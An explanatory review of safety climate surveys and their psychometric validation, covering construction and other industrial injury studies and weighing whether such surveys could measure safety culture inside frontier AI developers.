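# Can validated safety climate surveys measure safety culture inside AI developers?

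## What safety climate surveys measure, and why AI developers are a new case

A safety climate survey asks workers how their employer treats safety in practice. It usually consists of short statements that workers rate on a five-point scale of agreement. *Leading and lagging* (2010), by Payne, Bergman and colleagues, used the statement "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site" in a survey of a multinational chemical manufacturer. Researchers average the answers for a team, a site or a company and compare the averages with records of injuries, fires or harm to patients. They first developed the method in factories and later used it in mines, hospitals and energy plants, but did not design it for companies that train large AI models.

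### Culture and climate

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and the nuclear industry adopted it before its meaning was settled. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group accepted that much of this is intangible and proposed looking for tangible signs of it. The requirements it set out range from a questioning attitude among staff to sufficient people and money for the work. Outside the nuclear industry, the term more broadly means the shared assumptions, values and habits that shape how an organisation handles danger.

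Safety climate has a separate and slightly older origin. In 1980 Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, published a 40-item questionnaire he had tested in 20 Israeli industrial organisations. Workers in the same organisation tended to agree about how much safety mattered there, and organisations with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Zohar later defined safety climate as employees' perceptions of the policies, procedures and practices concerning safety. Payne and colleagues explain that policies set goals, procedures turn those goals into instructions, and top management is responsible for both. Practices are what the managers of each work group actually do. For example, a refinery may have a policy that any operator can halt production and a procedure for doing so. The practice is how the shift manager treats an operator who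 halts production on a busy night.

Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe safety climate as the surface of a safety culture at one moment, more open to conscious judgement than the assumptions underneath. Climate is therefore the part of a safety culture that workers can report on. Griffin and Curcuruto also note that researchers confuse the two terms, and that many "safety culture" surveys really measure climate. Researchers disagree about whether any questionnaire can measure the underlying culture.

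Climate also exists at more than one level. One roofer's belief that her foreman would back her for stopping work is individual-level climate. If her whole crew believes it, the crew's average score describes a group-level climate. That average means little unless the crew members give similar answers. Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, found that members of the same group did answer similarly in 53 work groups at a single manufacturer, and that the groups differed from one another. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, also found differences between groups within one organisation, although company-wide and group climates broadly matched. In that study, company climate affected behaviour only through group climate. A single company-wide score can therefore hide a team with a poor safety climate.

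### What a score can be checked against

On 23 March 2005, an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had interpreted its improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refining processes were under control. Personal safety concerns hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which typically hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people outside the site. A site can do well on one and badly on the other. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by how many staff lose work time to injuries. Climate surveys also need to separate the two kinds of safety, because an inspector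 may learn little about the state of the pressure valves from answers about protective gear.

A leading indicator relates to later events, and a lagging indicator relates to earlier ones. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the first with an amber traffic light, which comes before the red, and the second with the unemployment rate, which reflects a downturn that has already begun. A climate score can be both at once, because workers who expect shortcuts to go unpunished may cause a later accident, and workers who remember an earlier accident may rate the company lower for it. Hopkins found that neither the BP panel's report nor a guide from the British regulator was consistent about which measures are leading and which are lagging. The simplest rule for surveys is to call a score leading when it is compared with later accidents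 and lagging when it is compared with earlier ones.

Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict outcomes recorded later. A survey has it if, for example, the crews that score lowest in January go on to have the most injuries by December. Researchers disagree about how well climate surveys do this. *The predictive validity of safety climate*, a study of 292 employees at three heavy-manufacturing sites, starts from the premise that predictive validity "has not been firmly established". Griffin and Curcuruto treat it as demonstrated, citing a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 202 studies. But the outcomes they refer to include subjective measures as well as official records. If workers rate both the company's safety and their own behaviour on the same form, a correlation between the two ratings is weak evidence that the survey predicts later outcomes.

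Discriminant validity is evidence that a score measures something distinct from related things, such as staffing, morale or how much staff like their manager. If hospital wards differ in climate scores, but the difference disappears when comparing wards with equal numbers of nurses, the survey has mostly measured nursing levels. Badly chosen questions can also make a survey measure the wrong thing. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, object to items about how dangerous the job is, because firefighting is dangerous however well the fire service handles safety. They call this contamination. A contaminated survey may predict injuries very well simply because dangerous jobs cause more injuries.

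### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence comes as correlations. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to +1. A negative value means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises, as one hopes accidents do when climate scores rise. The further *r* is from zero, the stronger the relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

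Across 62 sites, Payne and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between agreement with the housekeeping statement and the more serious of two grades of spills and other environmental incidents in the following year. As hoped, sites with more agreement tended to have fewer of these incidents. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.18, so differences in housekeeping scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation between sites in those incidents. Payne and colleagues describe correlations above 0.20 as generally of interest, though a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation. A weak correlation can still be useful to a company with many sites and a limited number of inspectors, but a manager cannot conclude from it that a particular plant is safe.

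The table that contains the −0.42 has 96 correlations. By convention, a correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. About five of the 96 should therefore be significant even if climate and environmental incidents were unrelated, and the table has seven. The housekeeping result is among the strongest of the seven and also meets a stricter threshold, but seen alone it makes the survey look better than the full table warrants.

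### How climate is supposed to prevent accidents

Safety climate theory starts from the observation that people often work unsafely even when they know the rules and would be hurt themselves. In slides for a 2016 symposium, *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, Zohar reported that in 413 high-risk work groups, only 66 per cent of observable behaviour and 19 per cent of daily discussions were safety-oriented by the companies' own rules. Managers gradually adopted workarounds along with their workers.

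Griffin and Curcuruto explain this by comparing the consequences of each choice. A shortcut is certain to save ten minutes today, while the accident it could cause is unlikely and may be years off, so the shortcut nearly always looks better. Climate is supposed to change this by attaching quick and probable rewards to the safe choice, such as a supervisor's approval. Workers learn what earns approval mostly by watching, since a supervisor's reaction to a missed deadline may not match the written policy. Perceptions of how the company treats safety thus shape what workers expect it to reward, those expectations shape behaviour, and behaviour affects the number of accidents. Beus and colleagues therefore call climate a distant cause of injuries, and its effect can weaken at several steps.

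Tests of the middle links are often weak. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* (Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 278 construction workers in northern Italy before and after a 16-hour safety course. Workers who saw a better safety climate at the start also perceived more risk and knew more about safety, and they reported safer behaviour at the end. That fits the theory, except that the link between climate and behaviour here is knowledge and risk perception, where Zohar proposed expected rewards. But the workers described their own behaviour, and climate, risk perception and knowledge were all measured in the first survey, so the study cannot show which of those three came first.

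A negative correlation between safety climate scores and injuries can have two other explanations. Injuries may lower the scores, because workers judge from an injury how seriously management took the hazard. Beus and colleagues argue that studies comparing climate with past injuries test this reverse effect, whatever the researchers intended. A third factor may also drive both. For example, a plant that cuts its maintenance crew may get worse survey answers and more leaks, even if a poor safety climate caused none of the leaks.

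### What changes at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what outsiders know about safety in these companies comes from documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, had outside reviewers grade the leading developers for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research and disclosures, supplemented by a questionnaire to the companies. A climate survey would ask the staff, who know whether a launch date has ever taken priority over a safety test. Several features of these companies make it doubtful that the industrial results apply to them.

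On a building site, the workers who answer a safety climate survey are the ones who might fall off the scaffold, whereas an AI developer's mistakes mostly harm users and people who have never used the product. Refineries are a closer parallel because an explosion can reach the neighbours, so evidence from process safety should count for more than evidence about falls and cuts. The theory also changes a little. Self-protection gives industrial workers at least a weak motive for safety in routine work, but a researcher who skips a test of a model rarely risks injury, so safe behaviour would have to depend more on what the employer rewards.

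The worst outcomes are also missing from the data, a familiar problem in industry. Payne and colleagues had to exclude the most serious class of incident, which included property damage above $150,000, because too few had occurred to analyse. Hopkins describes the usual remedy, which is to count more frequent events that precede disasters, such as leaks that did not ignite. This makes some sense, since HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, observes that chance alone often decides whether a failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome. According to Morrow (2009), railways have judged their safety almost entirely by past incidents but increasingly want leading indicators, such as safety climate, to help them find unsafe conditions before an incident occurs. Refinery engineers know from past explosions which leaks to worry about, but nobody has yet lost control of a highly capable AI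 system with disastrous results, so no one can check which small failures lead to that outcome.

The staff also differ. The chemical workers rated statements about housekeeping, large backlogs and out-of-date drawings, some of which a machine-learning engineer would struggle to understand. Researchers and engineers at AI developers deal with hazards they are partly discovering as they work, and they have fewer settled rules to follow or break. Asking such people about safety goes back at least to the IAEA's 1991 report, which included questions for research and design organisations.

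Finally, there are very few companies to compare. The Future of Life Institute graded nine, four of which did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios. A staff survey by AIWI, an organisation that studies how AI employees raise concerns, is open to workers at six. A correlation of about 0.25 in either direction is statistically significant with 62 sites, but with nine companies it must reach about 0.67, far above any in the chemical manufacturer's environmental table. Comparing teams inside a company, as Zohar did with his 53 work groups, would give a larger sample, if the company allowed it.

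Whether a climate survey is worth running at an AI developer depends on three things. One is whether scores in the industries that have used these surveys longest predict recorded harm or mainly reflect harm that has already happened.

A climate survey should also measure something separate from resources. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If a low climate score only reflects a small safety team, a regulator could count the team instead of using a survey. Safety culture and resources are hard to separate even in principle, because the IAEA treats adequate staff and funding as part of safety culture, while Zohar's definition covers only what employees perceive. The BP panel had the same difficulty at the refineries. It believed that BP had not always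 provided adequate resources for process safety, but it could not establish whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money.

The last issue is whether someone can adapt the survey questions for people who train AI models and show that the new version still measures safety climate.

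## How the questionnaires are built and checked

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, searched 165 published studies and counted 67 different safety climate questionnaires. Psychologists call a questionnaire with fixed items and scoring rules an instrument. Turning completed questionnaires into a team score takes several steps, each with its own test. An instrument can pass nearly all of these tests before anyone has compared its scores with accident records.

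### The main instruments

*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers from all five Nordic countries wrote the questionnaire and first tried it on building sites. NFA, the Danish research centre that maintains the questionnaire, counts more than 950 studies and 140,000 respondents (NFA, 2026).

The Safety Climate Assessment Tool (S-CAT) is for American construction firms. Workers read five descriptions of a company, running from "inattentive" to "exemplary", and pick the one closest to their own, rather than rating how strongly they agree with a statement. Probst, Goldenhar and colleagues (2019), in *The Safety Climate Assessment Tool (S-CAT)*, argue that a firm can see from the next description what it would have to change, which it could not learn from an average score of 3.7. They wrote questions specific to construction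 partly because an earlier meta-analysis had found that industry-specific scales predict behaviour better than general ones, though they do not predict injuries better.

The two best-known hospital instruments are the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) and the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released the Hospital Survey in 2004 and a shorter version in 2019. Zohar and Luria's 2005 scale has matching sets of questions about top management and the direct supervisor, so researchers can score the company and the work group separately. Spector writes in *Accidents and Events*, an online list of safety questionnaires, that others have adapted the scale for nuclear plants.

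| Instrument | Items | Dimensions | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOSACQ-50 | 50 | 7: management's commitment, empowerment of workers and fairness after accidents; workers' commitment, refusal of risk, communication and trust in safety systems | "Management looks for causes, not guilty persons, when an accident occurs" |
| S-CAT | 37 | 8: management commitment, safety as a value, accountability, supervisors' leadership, worker involvement, communication, training, client involvement | Whether managers rarely come to the site, or come often and seek out workers |
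| SAQ | 30 in the Swedish operating-room version | 6: safety climate, teamwork, job satisfaction, recognition of stress, perceptions of management, working conditions | "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" |
| Hospital Survey | 42 in version 1.0; 32 main items in version 2.0 | 12 in version 1.0; 10 in version 2.0, including teamwork, response to error, handoffs and staffing | "Patient safety is never sacrificed to get more work done" (version 1.0) |
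| Zohar and Luria | 32 | 2 levels, with 16 items each | Whether the supervisor insists on the safety rules when work is behind schedule |
| Cross-industry scale | 30 | 7: leaders' commitment, communication, training, co-workers' practices, equipment and housekeeping, involvement, rewards | "My supervisor praises safe work behavior" |

The hospital instruments cover much more than safety climate. In the version tested in *Swedish translation and psychometric testing of the safety attitudes questionnaire*, only 7 of the 30 items belong to the safety climate part and 9 concern job satisfaction and stress, so an average over the whole questionnaire mixes safety with morale.

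The instruments also differ in whom the questions are about. Many NOSACQ-50 items begin "We who work here" because Kines and colleagues wanted each worker to act as an observer of the group. The SAQ item on being treated as a patient is about the respondent's own feelings, so two nurses who describe their ward's practices identically could answer it differently because one is more anxious.

### Writing and piloting the questions

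Most new questionnaires are based partly on old ones. For the cross-industry scale, Beus and colleagues pooled 1,504 items from the 62 questionnaires they could obtain, and three of them judged every item. They removed 570 items (38 per cent) that did not describe how a work group treats safety, such as "My job is hazardous". They removed another 428 as duplicates and 342 as badly written. A typical fault was asking two things at once, such as whether managers know about safety problems and act quickly on them. A worker whose managers know about problems but do nothing could not answer that accurately. They also removed 32 items that made sense in only one industry, then split one of the remaining items in two, which left 133.

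Researchers next check whether other people read the questions as intended. Kines and colleagues printed each of their items about the work group on a card and had six people who knew nothing about safety research each sort the cards under written definitions of the dimensions. On average, they put an item under the intended dimension only 52 per cent of the time, and at least one item was never placed correctly. The researchers then reworded, moved or deleted the 16 items with the worst results. The team that revised the Hospital Survey tested its wording in 56 interviews and then ran two pilot surveys, the second with 4,345 staff in 25 hospitals.

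Jargon is easy to miss when writing a questionnaire. One S-CAT item used the abbreviation PtD, for "prevention through design", and about a fifth of the 985 construction workers and managers who took the survey left the item blank. Probst and colleagues suspect that many did not know the term.

Pilots also show how many people answer without reading. Beus and colleagues put their 133 items online with five traps among them, such as "My supervisor insists that we vandalize company property". They recruited 1,505 respondents through a service that offered a $10 gift card, and rejected 943 for failing to disagree with three or more of the traps. Kines and colleagues checked more subtly, by mixing negatively worded statements with positive ones. Of 753 construction workers, they excluded 93 whose answers suggested that they had not noticed the difference.

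The answer scale also needs testing. In a trial with 139 construction workers, half of the forms had five answer options and half had four, leaving out "neither agree nor disagree". The options did not run in the expected order from least to most favourable for 22 items on the five-option form, compared with three on the four-option form. Kines and colleagues concluded that some workers had used the middle option to mean "I don't know", and dropped that option.

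### Checking that the items belong together

If several items measure the same thing, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others, once the researcher has reversed the scores of negatively worded items. This is internal consistency, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For items whose answers are about equally spread out, the formula is:

α = k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Here *k* is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. By convention, an alpha of 0.70 or more is acceptable.

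Alpha rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is 0.3, five items give an alpha of 0.68 and thirty give 0.93, although the thirty are no more closely related than the five. The alphas of 0.97 for the whole S-CAT and for the cross-industry scale are therefore less impressive than they look. A high alpha is harder to reach with a short scale. In the Swedish SAQ, the seven safety climate items reached 0.83, but the four on perceptions of management reached only 0.63 and the four on working conditions 0.59.

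A high alpha also does not show whether the items measure one thing or several related things. For that, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why some items correlate more than others. It treats each answer as a mixture:

answer = loading × factor + remainder

When scores are standardised and each item has one factor, the loading is the correlation between the item and its factor. The square of the loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. Loadings in the S-CAT run from 0.59 to 0.83, so the factors explain between about 35 and 69 per cent of the variation in each item. Beus and colleagues used loadings to cut their 133 items to 30, keeping the four highest-loading items in each dimension except leaders' commitment, where they kept six.

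The researcher then compares different arrangements of the factors by how well each reproduces the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 0.90 is usually acceptable and 0.95 good. For the S-CAT, a model with one factor had a CFI of 0.86, and a model with eight had 0.96. A model in which the eight factors all reflect one overall safety climate fit equally well, and Probst and colleagues chose it because it is simpler.

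Two models of a questionnaire's structure can fit the data equally well. With the 133 cross-industry items, a model with seven separate factors and one with seven factors under an overall climate both had a CFI of 0.76, and Beus and colleagues chose the second on theoretical grounds. The dimensions can also be nearly impossible to tell apart. Across 64 work groups at a petrochemical company, the scores for leaders' commitment and for safety communication correlated at 0.96, so a manager would learn very little from a small gap between them.

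### From individual answers to a group score

Everything so far can be done with a crowd of unconnected individuals. To give a score to a team, a researcher must also show that its members are describing the same thing. The usual index of within-group agreement for a single item compares the spread of answers in the team with the spread that random answering would produce:

r_wg = 1 − s² ÷ σ²

In this formula, s² is the variance of the team's answers and σ² is the variance expected if every answer option were equally likely. With *A* answer options, σ² = (A² − 1) ÷ 12, so for a five-point scale σ² = (25 − 1) ÷ 12 = 2.

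Suppose five members of a team answer 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 0.5, so their agreement is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. A second team answers 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4. Its mean is also 3, but its variance is 2, so its agreement is zero. Nobody on that team chose 3; three people think safety is fairly good and two think it is bad. An inspector would want to know who those two are and what work they do.

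The benchmark of random answers overstates agreement, because people who answer without thinking tend to favour positive answers and rarely spread their answers evenly over the scale. If 35 per cent of unthinking answers were 5, 40 per cent were 4, 15 per cent were 3 and 10 per cent were 2, the expected variance would be 0.9. The first team's agreement would then fall from 0.75 to 0.44.

Instruments with many items use an extended version of the index:

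r_wg(J) = J × r ÷ (J × r + 1 − r)

*J* is the number of items and *r* is the agreement on a single item, calculated from the average variance. Adding items raises the result of this formula even more than it raises alpha. On a 30-item scale, single-item agreement of 0.75 becomes 0.99, and single-item agreement of 0.20, which is close to random, becomes 0.88. Beus and colleagues reported a median agreement of 0.99 across 186 work groups at a Chilean mining company, a US refinery and a US petrochemical company. They also reported 0.97 against a benchmark of polite answers, which corresponds to about 0.52 on a single item. The work groups did agree, but less closely than 0.99 suggests.

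Agreement alone is not enough to make a useful score. If everybody in a company answers 4 to everything, every team agrees perfectly and the survey cannot distinguish one team from another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) deals with this by comparing the variation between teams with the variation inside them. It comes in two forms:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (n − 1) × MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ MSB

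*MSB* is the variance of the team averages multiplied by the team size *n*, and *MSW* is the average variance inside teams. ICC(1) estimates the share of all variation in answers that lies between teams. ICC(2) estimates how reliable the team averages are, or roughly how well they would correlate with the averages of a different set of *n* members from the same teams. If each team has ten members, MSB is 2 and MSW is 0.5, then ICC(1) is 1.5 ÷ 6.5 = 0.23 and ICC(2) is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

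In the first NOSACQ study, ICC(1), the share of variation in scores that lies between groups, ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 for the seven dimensions across 34 building sites. For the cross-industry scale it was 0.22, so nearly four-fifths of the variation was between colleagues in the same work group. Averaging each group's answers cancels out much of this individual variation. ICC(2), the reliability of those averages, was 0.57 to 0.79 for the building sites, which had about 16 respondents each, and 0.65 for the cross-industry work groups, which had about seven. With four people per team, an ICC(1) of 0.22 would give an ICC(2) of only 0.53, which is a problem for any company with very small teams.

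Researchers calculate the group score only after these checks, usually by averaging each person's answers and then averaging across people. For the Hospital Survey, AHRQ instead reports the percentage of positive answers, which for a favourable statement on a five-point scale means a 4 or a 5. The two teams in the example have the same mean, but the team that answered 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 is 20 per cent positive and the divided team is 60 per cent positive. A hospital that used these percentages to decide where to send inspectors would choose the first team when it should choose the divided one.

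### Questions that measure something else

None of these checks detects a question that is consistent and widely agreed on but isn't about safety climate. Beus and colleagues looked for such questions directly in their 2010 meta-analysis. Two professors of organisational psychology and two doctoral students read 29 instruments, ranging from 3 to 69 items, with the authors' names removed. They calculated the share of each instrument's items that ask about something other than safety climate, called content contamination. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much of the subject each instrument left out. Each rater worked alone before the four met to settle their differences.

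Beus and colleagues found that, among studies that compared climate with earlier injuries, instruments more contaminated by stray items produced stronger correlations. They had expected stray items to add noise and so weaken the correlation with injuries. Instruments that left out more of the subject produced weaker correlations, as expected. In studies of groups, contamination and missing content together explained 79 per cent of the differences between results, but there were only nine results, and an equation with two explanatory variables can fit nine points well by luck. In studies of individuals, which supplied 28 results, the two explained 13 per cent.

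Much of the effect probably comes from questions about how dangerous the job is, which appeared in half of the instruments with any contamination. In studies of groups, job-risk scores had an estimated correlation of −0.47 with earlier injuries, compared with −0.29 for safety climate as a whole, although the job-risk figure comes from just three studies. Removing these questions may therefore give researchers a better measure of climate but a weaker correlation to publish. At an AI developer, a question about how dangerous the company's models are would have the same fault, because it would lower the scores of teams that handle the riskiest models, however carefully they work.

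Neither contamination nor missing content had a detectable effect in studies that used climate to predict later injuries. But the questionnaires in those studies averaged only 4 per cent contamination, compared with 28 per cent in the studies of groups and earlier injuries, so any effect of contamination would have been hard to detect. Beus and colleagues think that more contaminated questionnaires would have inflated the correlations with later injuries too.

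Experts also disagree about which questions measure something other than safety climate. Beus and colleagues treated a supervisor's competence as a contaminant, because a competent supervisor may still neglect safety. NOSACQ-50 includes questions about management's competence in safety, on the grounds that competence is part of what makes workers trust their managers. A contamination score therefore depends on how the raters define safety climate.

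### Whether a survey can reach culture

Frank Guldenmund, a safety scientist at Delft University of Technology, has persistently criticized the use of questionnaires to study safety culture. He describes culture as layered, with unspoken assumptions at the core and attitudes and visible practices around them. On this view, a questionnaire records the attitudes people are willing to state, and largely reflects their general opinion of management. People cannot report assumptions they have never noticed. For example, an engineer who has never wondered whether the standard tests miss a class of hazard will sincerely agree that her team takes testing seriously.

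By a simple count, 17 of the 30 items in the cross-industry scale mention the supervisor. A popular supervisor could therefore raise the scores for communication, involvement and rewards without doing anything different about safety. The very high correlations between these dimensions are consistent with this.

Critics also point out that the factors change from one study to the next. Zohar's 1980 questionnaire had eight. Brown and Holmes found three when they tried it on American workers in 1986, and Dedobbeleer and Béland found two on construction sites in 1991. If safety climate had a definite structure, different researchers should find roughly the same one. Kines and colleagues accepted this criticism of the older questionnaires and gave it as a reason for writing a new one.

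Defenders of surveys reply that shared perceptions guide behaviour. They argue that if workers act on what they see managers reward, a researcher can predict how they will act without knowing the company's deepest assumptions. The site-level results fit this view. In the first NOSACQ study, differences between building sites explained 8 to 19 per cent of the variation in climate scores but only 4 per cent of the variation in personal motivation to work safely. Climate scores thus seem to reflect something about the site as well as the workers' temperament.

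The record on replication has also improved. The structure of the cross-industry scale held in all three companies, in two languages. The structure of NOSACQ-50 fit less well, with a CFI of 0.88 in a Swedish food company and 0.86 in a mixed sample that included nurses and airport staff, both slightly below the usual minimum. Kines and colleagues attribute this to the negatively worded items, which tend to form a separate factor because some people misread them. Replication within each instrument doesn't show that different instruments agree. The field still has no common set of dimensions and items, according to *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations*, which develops another scale.

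A questionnaire is a reasonable way to find out whether staff expect trouble for delaying a launch, because their perceptions are what the company wants to measure. It will not reveal a blind spot that everyone shares, because a shared blind spot produces high scores and close agreement among staff. Kines and colleagues report that the safety researcher Andrew Hale argued that believing you have an ideal safety culture is itself a warning sign. Finding shared blind spots takes methods that do not rely on staff already knowing about them, such as observing the work and investigating what went wrong.

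### What "validated" means

Publishers and consultants often describe an instrument as validated, as if validation were a single test. NFA's *Safety Climate Questionnaire*, the official page for NOSACQ-50, says that pilot tests in various industries "confirm its reliability and validity". Those tests were fairly thorough, covering internal consistency, factor structure and differences between sites, but every outcome in them came from the workers' own answers. At site level, six of the seven dimensions correlated significantly with the safety violations that workers admitted to, with the strongest correlation at −0.66. Kines and colleagues acknowledge that using the same people for both measurements probably inflates these correlations, and they call for tests against outside records.

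Probst and colleagues compared companies' S-CAT scores with their most recent injury rates. Because the injuries came first, the S-CAT was a lagging indicator in that test. Also, 24 per cent of the respondents were safety managers or directors, who had a stake in the answer. Beus and colleagues compared the scores of 64 work groups at the petrochemical company with injuries in the following six months. The correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries between groups.

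They also claimed that their scale predicts better than an older ten-item scale by Zohar, which the same workers completed. The evidence for this is weak. The older scale's correlation with later injuries was −0.21, and for all later safety incidents the two scales' correlations were nearly equal, at −0.18 and −0.19. The new scale appeared better mainly because its results were statistically significant in a more elaborate model, while most of the older scale's were not. With only 64 groups, a very small difference can determine whether a result is significant.

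Discriminant validity usually gets the least attention. Across the three companies, group scores on the cross-industry scale correlated at 0.80 with the same workers' ratings of how safely their group behaved. Beus and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two "empirically indistinguishable", and attribute it partly to similar wording and to placing both sets of questions in one survey.

A survey's validation also depends on the setting in which it was tested. Kines and colleagues recommend testing an instrument again before using it in a new context, and they found that some of their own items worked differently across Nordic countries, even though everyone in that study was in the same trade. Moving from a building site to an AI developer is a much bigger change than moving from Denmark to Finland. An AI developer could use NOSACQ-50 and truthfully call it a validated instrument, but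 nobody would know whether its factors, agreement within teams or correlation with harm still held there.

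## Injury studies in construction and other physical work

Among the petrochemical company's 64 work groups, climate scores correlated at −0.25 with injuries over the next six months. With so few groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.47. A meta-analysis can narrow that range by pooling many studies. Three teams have done this for safety climate and injuries, using studies from industries such as steelmaking, construction, chemicals and health care.

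### The pooled results

Sharon Clarke published the earliest of these meta-analyses in 2006. According to Beus and colleagues, she found a correlation of −0.33 in studies that measured climate first and injuries afterwards, and −0.22 in studies that looked back at earlier injuries. Her figures suggest that surveys predict later injuries better than they reflect earlier ones. But Clarke combined studies of individual workers with studies of whole groups, and the two types of study give quite different results.

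*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) collected 90 published studies, not all of them about climate, and analyzed individuals and groups separately. A worker's view of the safety climate correlated at −0.14 with that worker's accidents and injuries, while a group's average score correlated at −0.39 with the group's. The paper did not separate earlier injuries from later ones, and only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time.

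Beus and colleagues made both distinctions in their 2010 meta-analysis. They excluded any study in which the injuries and the survey might have overlapped in time, because nobody could tell which came first.

| Meta-analysis | Climate score | Injuries | Number of results | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individual | Earlier or later | 27 | 27,639 people | −0.14 |
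| Christian and colleagues | Group | Earlier or later | 13 | 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individual | Earlier | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group | Earlier | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Group | Later | 11 | 448 groups | −0.24 |

They could not pool results for individual climate and later injuries, because they found only one such study, of 49 workers.

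At group level, climate has a slightly weaker relationship with later injuries than with earlier ones, the opposite of Clarke's finding. The mix of studies may explain the difference. In the Beus data, 32 of the 42 results on earlier injuries came from individuals, whose correlations are weak, while all 11 pooled results on later injuries came from groups. Combining individual and group results would therefore make climate appear to predict later injuries better than it reflects earlier ones.

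Group scores probably predict injuries better than individual scores for two reasons. Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual workers, leaving what the group agrees on. Injuries are also rare. Most workers have none in a given year, which leaves little variation for a climate score to predict, but a group of 30 may have several. Beus and colleagues think shared perceptions matter more, but they could not rule out the second explanation.

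It is less clear why Christian and colleagues found a group correlation as strong as −0.39. They used only articles from peer-reviewed journals, while Beus and colleagues also searched for dissertations and conference papers. If journals tend to reject studies that find no relationship, a meta-analysis of published articles will overstate it. The sets are also small, with 13 results in one and 10 or 11 in the others, so chance could explain part of the gap.

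### How useful a correlation of −0.24 is

For a company that wants early warning, the most relevant figure is the correlation of −0.24 between group climate and later injuries. It includes a small correction for the unreliability of the questionnaires. The uncorrected average is −0.22, which is closer to what a company would get from a real survey.

Squaring −0.24 gives about 0.06, so climate scores account for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in later injuries between groups. Another way to express the same correlation is to pick two groups at random and ask how often the one with the better climate has fewer injuries. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the probability is:

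P = 1/2 + arcsin(|r|) ÷ π

With *r* = −0.24 and the arcsine in radians, this gives 0.5 + 0.242 ÷ 3.142 = 0.577, or about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The −0.39 from Christian and colleagues gives 63. These figures are only a rough guide, because real injury counts are not normally distributed and in many pairs neither group would have any injuries.

### Why the results vary so much

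The 11 results behind the −0.24 differ widely, and chance differences between small samples explain only about 37 per cent of the spread. Beus and colleagues describe the rest with a credibility interval, which estimates the range of true correlations across workplaces and runs from −0.65 to 0.18. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. For the uncorrected average, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.37 to −0.07, so the average relationship is probably real.

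A survey could predict injuries rather well at a workplace where the true correlation is near −0.65, but where it is near 0.18, crews with better scores would have slightly more injuries. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one workplace in eight has a correlation of zero or above. The credibility intervals for earlier injuries also include zero, at −0.66 to 0.08 for groups and −0.39 to 0.07 for individuals. A company that adopts a climate survey therefore cannot assume that the average result applies to it.

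Beus and colleagues found a weaker correlation when researchers counted injuries for longer after the survey. The length of the counting period explained 39 per cent of the differences between results. They had reasons to expect a change in either direction. Counting for longer gives rare injuries time to occur, which should make a relationship easier to detect, but managers leave and equipment changes, so an old score may no longer describe the workplace. The average period was only nine and a half months. Eleven results are too few to show when a score goes out of date, but a company that surveys its staff every two years may be relying on outdated information for much of that time.

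The correlation with injuries also depends on what the survey asks about. Workers' perception of management commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries across 10 results and 431 groups. Its credibility interval was −0.41 to −0.18, so the relationship held fairly consistently. Safety reporting also had a correlation of −0.30, but in only three results. Safety procedures and safety communication each had a correlation of 0.19, meaning that groups with better scores had slightly more injuries. Those figures rest on four results and 96 groups each, and their intervals include zero, so the positive correlations may be due to chance. Dangerous workplaces may also have more procedures and hold more safety meetings.

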